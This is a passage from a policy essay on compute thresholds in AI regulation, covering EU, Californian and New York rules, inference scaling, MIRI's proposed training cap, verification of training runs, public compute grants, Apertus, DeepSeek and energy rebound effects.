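Training costs give a rough idea of where a threshold might influence decisions. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, training on H100s costs about $14 million at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and $140 million at the American threshold of 10^26. Extra duties costing $2 million (an invented figure) would add 14% to the first and 1.4% to the second. A start-up with an open-weight model just under 10^25 might reasonably stop there. A company that can afford 10^26 would probably not train a less capable model to save $2 million.

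### The case for counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in 2024. Compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training, when the finished model can't yet be tested. It also rises with a developer's resources, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. They recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination, and advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

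Caputo adds that large training runs require scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so governments can see roughly who is capable of one. He also points out that Europe's threshold matters more in practice than a presumption might suggest, because the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can't evaluate every general-purpose model, and 10^25 FLOP gives it a list to start from.

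The 10^25 FLOP threshold excludes most models. A model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach it, nearly fourteen times what Meta used for Llama 3 8B. A hospital or small software company that adapts such a model doesn't have to do a risk assessment designed for companies like OpenAI.

### A poor measure of danger

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that compute thresholds are short-sighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relation between training compute and risk can change, and that risk does not always rise with compute. GPT-4, for example, is above the European threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched the much later GPT-5 on general tests, is below it. Counted training compute can therefore understate what a model can do.

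A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two ways. As the largest runs grow, it covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. The compute needed for a given ability also drops, so newer models with that ability may fall below the threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears at 10^26 FLOP and the compute it requires falls sixfold a year. Two years later, it would require 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would go from 5 × 10^26 to about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP over the same two years.

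A government should raise the threshold if the law is meant to keep track of the most advanced companies, and lower it if the law is meant to control one particular ability. The AI Act is closer to the first aim because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. California's definition of catastrophic risk fits the second aim better because it uses fixed amounts of harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But the state's threshold was chosen to exclude companies behind the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models may one day pose such risks and that it may then need another law.

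Hooker's criticism is strongest against a regime that relies on compute alone, which the AI Act doesn't quite do. The Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above that threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider, beginning with the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation. The Commission can use this power to correct individual errors, but only after someone there notices the model.

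### Computation after training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes a more specific objection. Training thresholds don't count the extra computation that a finished model can do on each task. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra inference

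A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP, because 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would fall below every threshold for systemic risk or frontier models in the table above, although an equally capable model without the extra inference compute would exceed them all.

Nobody could afford a 10,000-fold increase in inference for every question, but a user might pay for it on a few important ones. Ord also notes that, as described earlier, extra inference helps most when a program can check the answer, and that its benefits often level off. A weak model may therefore gain nothing from most of the increase. The calculation gives an upper range for some tasks, not a rate that applies to all of them.

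The problem is smaller when the inference takes place during training. If a company has a model reason at length and then trains on the results, both the European and Californian counts include much of that computation, but not the computation later used to run the finished model.

A law could also count the compute used for inference, but that amount depends on what each user does, so the same model might be above the threshold when working on a hard proof and below it on an easier task. Ord considers a two-part threshold instead. It would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their later training lets them make good use of long reasoning. Regulators would have to decide which models meet the second condition, so the rule would lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive as a measure.

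In September 2026 Ansari compared the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary approach and found that none attaches duties to inference. The frontier definitions in California and New York, which the comparison didn't include, also count only training compute. No amount of inference by itself brings a model under any of these rules, but some duties continue after training. Once a model has crossed the European threshold, its developer must keep assessing risks and report serious incidents for as long as people use it. In California, large developers must also report on their internal use of frontier models.

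Ansari also assessed 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting how people run models, and 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. None is adequate against a determined state that runs the model on its own machines. Records of individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy far more than a record of one training run.

### Other tests a law could use

SB 53 lists useful criteria for a good definition. It requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The next table applies two of these criteria to the main alternatives.

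| Test | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Approximately | Only with the developer's records | Loose relation to danger |
| Measured capability | Only as a forecast | Yes, with access to the model | Tests are costly and can miss abilities |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Usually, from its accounts | No relation to what the model can do |
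| Cost of training | Approximately | With difficulty | Its coverage changes with prices |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a government cares about. But an evaluator can't test a model before it exists, and the developer may already have used it internally by the time results arrive. Someone also has to choose which of the thousands of available models to test. Regulators can use compute to make that choice, then use capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. European law already partly follows this approach, requiring developers to evaluate models that cross 10^25 FLOP.

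California's revenue test protects small companies more directly than a compute threshold does. But a new company with little revenue and several billion dollars from investors could easily pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP without facing the law's more demanding duties. The state counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so those duties would also reach a fast-growing company late.

Earlier bills also used the cost of training. A 2024 California bill, later vetoed, covered models above 10^26 operations if the compute also cost more than $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis. New York's original act had the same two conditions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). JD Supra reports that the act defined large developers by their total spending on such models and exempted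 universities doing academic research. Falling prices weaken cost tests. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million today and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation next year, the same run will cost $100 million and no longer qualify.

Governments could also change the threshold as the technology changes. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act contains no formula or timetable for this. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset California's threshold from 2027. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but according to a California Legislature analysis, that power was replaced by yearly recommendations to lawmakers, the first due by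 1 January 2027. Using recommendations keeps the decision with elected politicians but requires a new law for every change.

### A cap on training

In November 2025, MIRI published one of the most detailed proposals for a compute cap, a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It is meant to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely. The draft sets limits by training compute.

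| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the draft | Models in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No limit | AlphaFold 2 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed under monitoring | Llama 3 8B |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | Kimi K2.5, GPT-4, Grok 4 |

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. People could keep using most current AI systems, but no one could train a new one on the scale of GPT-4. Training for the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above would have to stop after about 2.4 trillion tokens, a tenth of the number needed to reach the European threshold.

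Small projects would keep a good deal of freedom, because the draft requires registration and monitoring only for groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A small laboratory using them could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and so enter the monitored range without anyone noticing. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about five years.

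### How anyone would check

Existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and a false report might lead to a fine. Under a cap, rival governments would each need independent evidence that the other wasn't secretly training a forbidden model.

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods for providing it. Some are ready. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large data centre. Programs that classify computing jobs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were AI training and a program classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 19 of the 20 training jobs and 49 of the other 980. Researchers haven't systematically tested how well these programs work when someone tries to hide the training.

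Power use would also be a weak sign of a training run at the level of MIRI's cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP in one month needs about 1,000 H100s, which draw roughly a megawatt with cooling. Many ordinary data centres use that much, so inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

The most direct method is a meter inside each chip that counts operations and stops the chip at a limit. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the meters, or five and a half to eight years in total. Today's H100s already contain counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and the firmware that gives access to them offers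 little protection against tampering.

Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if inspectors can tell afterwards that someone has tried to tamper with it. Nuclear inspectors similarly use seals that show when someone has opened a container. This makes verification easier to achieve, but inspectors still need access to the sites.

### Objections to a cap

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop a lot of useful work along with dangerous work. It would apply equally to a model for designing weapons and a better general assistant, and Kimi K2.5 was trained with almost six times that much compute. For people who think the danger of today's models is modest, that is a lot to give up for protection against a system that may be decades away. MIRI thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, which would make the lost benefits small by comparison. The two sides disagree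 mostly about the danger, and less about where to set the limit.

Better algorithms would also make the cap less effective. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, then after three years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 now, which is more than was used to train GPT-4. To keep abilities from increasing, the cap would have to fall every year. To address this, MIRI proposes also banning research that advances towards superintelligence. That would be much harder to enforce than a limit on hardware, because ideas are easy to hide and governments would have to watch researchers as well as data centres.

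Ord's argument also applies to a cap on training, because existing models would stay in use and their owners could still give them more inference compute. MIRI concedes that changes in how developers build AI could make its agreement less effective, and that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

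## Public funding, access to chips and energy rules

Governments also influence the scale of AI development through the computing time they pay for and the chips they let companies buy. Free computing time can let a university or small company train a model it couldn't otherwise afford. The terms vary widely, and some programmes accept only large models.

### Who can get public computing time

In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers, teachers and students access to computing time, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the National Science Foundation (NSF) is making the programme permanent, according to GovExec (2026).

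In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego. The award covers coordination, a shared portal and training, but computing time still depends on what agencies, universities and companies contribute. For example, NSF announced a million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips from the cloud company Voltage Park. The programme suits both small and large projects. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a university guide, describes both start-up allocations for testing code and training jobs on hundreds of chips.

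CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, is not yet open to applications. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, set up a consortium to plan it and, according to the text on Counsel Stack, requires a report by 1 January 2027 on costs, possible funding, governance and terms of use. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the project, noted in May 2026 that the legislature had provided no money. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed no report.

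Britain and the European Union publish the size of their grants, which the table gives in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The British figures come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and the European ones from IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025).

| Route | Who qualifies | GPU hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | Researchers in any UK organisation | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months |
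| UK Rapid Access | UK companies up to medium size | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months |
| UK AI Open Access | UK researchers and developers in priority sciences | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| EU Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months |
| EU Fast Lane | Companies with some experience | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months |
| EU Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3 to 12 months |

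In Europe, companies can get computing time through the EU's AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with support staff. There are 19 of them, plus 13 smaller "antennas". Small and medium-sized companies pay nothing, while larger ones can pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. The process favours small projects because modest requests get quick answers. A company can get Playground time within two working days and Fast Lane approval within four, while large requests go through peer review. In return, EuroHPC JU, which runs the machines, requires users to acknowledge the help in publications, contribute to publicity events and write a final report.

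The large British grants have stricter conditions. In its *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, the UK government asked applicants to show that their research depended on "scaling up access to compute resource". The other criteria concerned scientific fit, ambition and responsible research, and none explicitly rewarded using fewer chips or less energy. A team whose method needs less computing power can still apply through the Gateway route.

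Companies also have to pay part of the project's cost. For industrial research, computing time can make up at most 70% of a small company's eligible costs. If the time is worth £700,000, the company must spend at least £300,000 of its own on things like staff. For development closer to a product, the limit is 45%, so the company would have to spend about £860,000 to get the same amount of time. The requirement discourages companies from asking for time they don't need, but it also excludes those that can't raise the money.

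### What the largest British grant could train

Isambard-AI, the supercomputer behind the British grants, uses NVIDIA's GH200 chips. Switzerland trained its public language model, Apertus, on the same type of chip, so that training run gives a realistic rate for converting GPU hours into FLOP. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU hours, or 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU hour. At that rate, 1.4 million GPU hours would yield about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

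The 6 million hours leave out failures and downtime. With these included, the team expects that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million hours. The grant would then yield about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train either of these models:

- 8 billion parameters on about 22 trillion tokens, half as many again as Meta used for Llama 3 8B
- 32 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens

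The second option is close to a real case, the training of Olmo 3 32B, an open American model. Lecture notes by tsamardzic put that training at about 1.4 million H100 hours.

Even the smallest Open Access grant, 50,000 hours, would yield about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast could have used combined. Frontier models are still far out of reach, since training Grok 4 would take about 80 times as much computation as the 8 million hours shared among all the call's winners could provide.

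### Programmes that require a large model

Two European competitions have set a minimum size for entrants' AI models. Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge* describes the earlier one, in which four companies each won €250,000 and 2 million hours of computing time. Their models had to have at least 30 billion parameters.

The next competition raised the minimum model size to 400 billion parameters. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists the terms. Applicants needed a record of building models with more than 100 billion parameters, which excluded almost every small laboratory. The single winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing resources for a year and must release the model's weights openly. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company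 Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

A minimum parameter count is a poor way to select for capability. The rules encourage mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model with 400 billion parameters might use only 20 billion for each token. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model of the same size would need twenty times as much, but both would qualify. The rules would exclude a dense model with 100 billion parameters, even though it could take more compute to train than the sparse one and perform better. A performance target with a limit on compute would reward developers for finding the smallest model that meets the target.

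The planned AI gigafactories are larger still. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists minimum sizes of 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of three others. If the chips were no faster than H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, a 75,000-chip site could repeat the main Apertus training run in under three days.

The headline investment in the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, but Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment at only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Private investors would supply most of the money, and governments would help by buying computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets bid deadlines of 3 December 2026 for one part of the tender and 4 February 2027 for the other. The gigafactories should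 open within 18 months of the selection in early 2027.

A very large data centre can serve small projects. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) promises a particular focus on start-ups and small companies, and lists fine-tuning and running models among the uses. How much computing time these companies get will depend on access rules and prices. The tender also requires good practice in energy and water use, but this applies to the buildings, so an efficient data centre can still use its electricity on a model much larger than the job needs.

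### Apertus: what a public model can achieve

Apertus is an example of a large public investment in one family of models. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, funding for this and related models included over 10 million GPU hours and support from the institutes' governing board. At $2 per hour, 10 million hours would be worth $20 million, and they equal about seven of the largest British grants or 200 of the smallest Open Access grants.

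The first version came out in September 2025 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the weights, training code, intermediate versions and scripts for rebuilding the training data. They excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from copies of the web made before the opt-out. To stop the model from repeating its training text verbatim, they also left some tokens out of the loss calculation, so it was never trained to predict whole passages word for word.

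The next table compares the 70-billion-parameter version with three other models, using the team's own tests. The compute figures for the other three come from the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

| | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Fully open | Yes | Yes | No | No |
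| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8% | 44.3% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 47.0% | 41.8% | 66.8% | 74.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Common sense in several languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 40.4% | 51.5% |

Lack of compute doesn't explain Apertus's low scores. Qwen2.5-72B used only slightly more compute, and Qwen3-8B scored higher than Apertus on four of the five tests with about a quarter as much. Part of Qwen3-8B's advantage came from distillation, though, and the table doesn't count the compute used to train its teacher models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the other models had extra reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and programming, and that Apertus had not yet had this training. The limits on Apertus's data probably lowered its scores too.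 But OLMo 2 is also fully open and did better on three of the tests with less than a fifth of Apertus's compute, so openness alone doesn't explain the gap.

Apertus did best in languages other than English, where its developers had invested most. The Swiss canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to the model, which can run without sending personal papers to a foreign company. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the model has been downloaded four million times and that the project's community lead knows of at least 70 external deployments. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that it was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

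Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, using about an eighth of the original compute. In *Apertus 1.5*, the Zurich software agency Liip compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 20 questions. Luna won six, Apertus won two and twelve were ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liip told Swissinfo that it hadn't yet used Apertus in client work.

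One of the project's leaders says it is "not about competing with frontier models" (CSCS, 2026). By that standard, the funding produced a useful model, which outsiders can inspect and which has users in translation and journalism. It is less clear that the model needed 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found a smaller gap between their two model sizes than is usual in other families, and CSCS has since presented 16 compact versions for modest hardware. Swissinfo reports a debate over the share of public computing time the project uses.

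### Grants, purchasing rules and energy labels

Few rules require a developer or buyer to justify the size of a model. The closest is France's general framework for frugal AI, which the standards body AFNOR published in June 2024 as Spec 2314 after work led by the ecology ministry. It distinguishes *efficient* AI, which does a given job with fewer resources, from *frugal* AI. To call a service frugal, its supplier must first show that the job needs AI and that a less demanding solution wouldn't meet the same need. The framework also recommends 31 good practices. It is voluntary, and its conditions bind a supplier only if a buyer, such as a public body, writes them into a contract.

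Reporting rules are more common. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this information to regulators on request but need not publish it. Apertus is exempt because it is fully open and below the systemic-risk threshold, but its developers still published an estimate of 5 gigawatt-hours for the main training run. A separate EU directive requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use, but these figures cover whole buildings and don't show which model used the electricity.

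Energy labels would let buyers compare how much energy models use. The best-known attempt is the AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face, Salesforce and other partners launched in February 2025. It measures the energy models use on standard tasks, such as summarising text, and gives each model one to five stars relative to others doing the same task. Salesforce published scores for some of its own models at the launch, but that doesn't show that the label changes which models buyers choose. Buyers also need an accuracy figure, because the stars cover only energy and a very efficient model may fail at the job.

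### Whether research rewards scale too much

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Gaël Varoquaux, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker argue that researchers and companies treat size as a sign of quality, even though smaller models do as well or better on many practical tasks. Researchers who want recognition therefore work on problems that suit large models and large data sets. Those without enough chips depend on the companies that own them, which gives these companies influence over what the field studies. The three writers want papers to report their computing costs, and they ask reviewers not to demand larger experiments when small ones can answer the question.

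*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, gives the standard reply. Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. On this view, the field rewards scale because scale has worked. Small experiments can also mislead, because the advantage of some methods, such as the transformer, grows with the size of the training run.

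Sutton's history is about which methods do best in the long run, so it doesn't settle how large a model a hospital or weather service should build today. A reviewer has good reason to ask for large experiments when a paper claims that a method will improve frontier models, but little reason when it claims that a method can detect tumours on one type of scan. Every applicant for a large grant under the British call is asked to show a need for more compute, which is a sensible way to ration scarce chips. There is no equivalent reward for someone who shows that less compute is enough.

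### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

American export controls have made some Chinese developers work with fewer or slower chips than they wanted. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A year later, the United States restricted the H800 too. It imposed the controls to slow China's progress and did not intend their effect on efficiency.

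DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report gives enough detail for a comparison with Apertus.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 70 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| GPU hours | 2.8 million | 6 million |
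| FLOP per GPU hour | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

DeepSeek got about as much computation per hour from its restricted chips as the Swiss team got from unrestricted ones. Its engineers did much of the arithmetic in an eight-bit format and arranged the work so that chips rarely waited for one another. Most of the reduction in chip-hours came from the mixture-of-experts design, which halved the active parameters.

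The report puts the cost at $5.6 million, the number of hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2. DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and failed experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost $51 million to buy. The later figure of $294,000 for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, leaves out the cost of V3. These are fair prices for repeating a run that someone has already worked out how to do, but they are little guide to what it takes to build a company that can do it.

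It is hard to tell from DeepSeek's case how scarcity affects development, because nobody knows what the company would have built with unlimited chips. It also wasn't severely short of them, since its parent company had bought thousands of advanced chips before the controls. Meanwhile, developers everywhere were learning to train models more cheaply. Still, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money, which suggests he would have used more chips if he could.

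In AISI's cybersecurity tests, DeepSeek's 2026 model V4-Pro was cheap and only a few months behind the leading American models on short tasks, but it fell further behind on the long network exercise. A shortage of chips for reinforcement learning could explain this, but so could different training priorities. Scarce chips didn't prevent DeepSeek from building cheap, capable models, and may even have helped, but DeepSeek doesn't seem to have found a substitute for scale on the longest tasks.

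### When cheaper use raises total energy

More efficient models don't necessarily reduce the total electricity that AI uses. When each query gets cheaper, people tend to make more of them, which economists call the *rebound effect*. Total energy is the number of queries multiplied by the energy per query. If the energy per query falls by a share s, the total returns to its old level once the number of queries has grown by a factor of

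1 / (1 − s)

Suppose a service answers 100 million queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, using 30 megawatt-hours a day. If it cuts the energy per query by 60%, to 0.12 watt-hours, it can answer 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many queries with the same energy.

| Queries per day afterwards | Total energy per day | Change from before |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 12 MWh | 60% less |
| 200 million | 24 MWh | 20% less |
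| 250 million | 30 MWh | None |
| 400 million | 48 MWh | 60% more |

If use doubles, total energy consumption falls by 6 megawatt-hours instead of 18, so the rebound cancels two-thirds of the expected saving. Smaller savings are cancelled by less growth in use. Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimated that a general switch to efficient models would save 27.8%, and growth in use of about 40% would cancel that saving.

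How much use grows depends partly on the price. If the price per query falls by the same 60% as the energy per query, total energy use rises only if demand is *elastic*, meaning that the number of queries grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Electricity is only part of the price, so saving electricity alone would have a weaker effect. But a smaller model also needs less chip time, which lowers the price further and makes a large rebound more likely.

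Google's AI efficiency and total electricity use have both risen. The company estimated that the energy used by a typical text query to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. These figures don't measure a rebound, meaning extra use caused by greater efficiency, because the periods differ and the data centres also run search, video and many other services. Some of the new queries would also have come anyway as people discovered the product. Isolating the rebound would require knowing how many queries users would have made without the efficiency gain.

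An energy label or a grant for efficient models can lower the energy used per answer without limiting the total. To limit the total, a government has to cap electricity use itself, for instance by restricting how much power a data centre can draw from the grid. The risk of rebound, where efficiency leads to more use, is much lower for a buyer with a fixed amount of work. A hospital that summarises 2,000 letters a day won't receive more letters because summaries have become cheaper, so it keeps nearly all of the saving.
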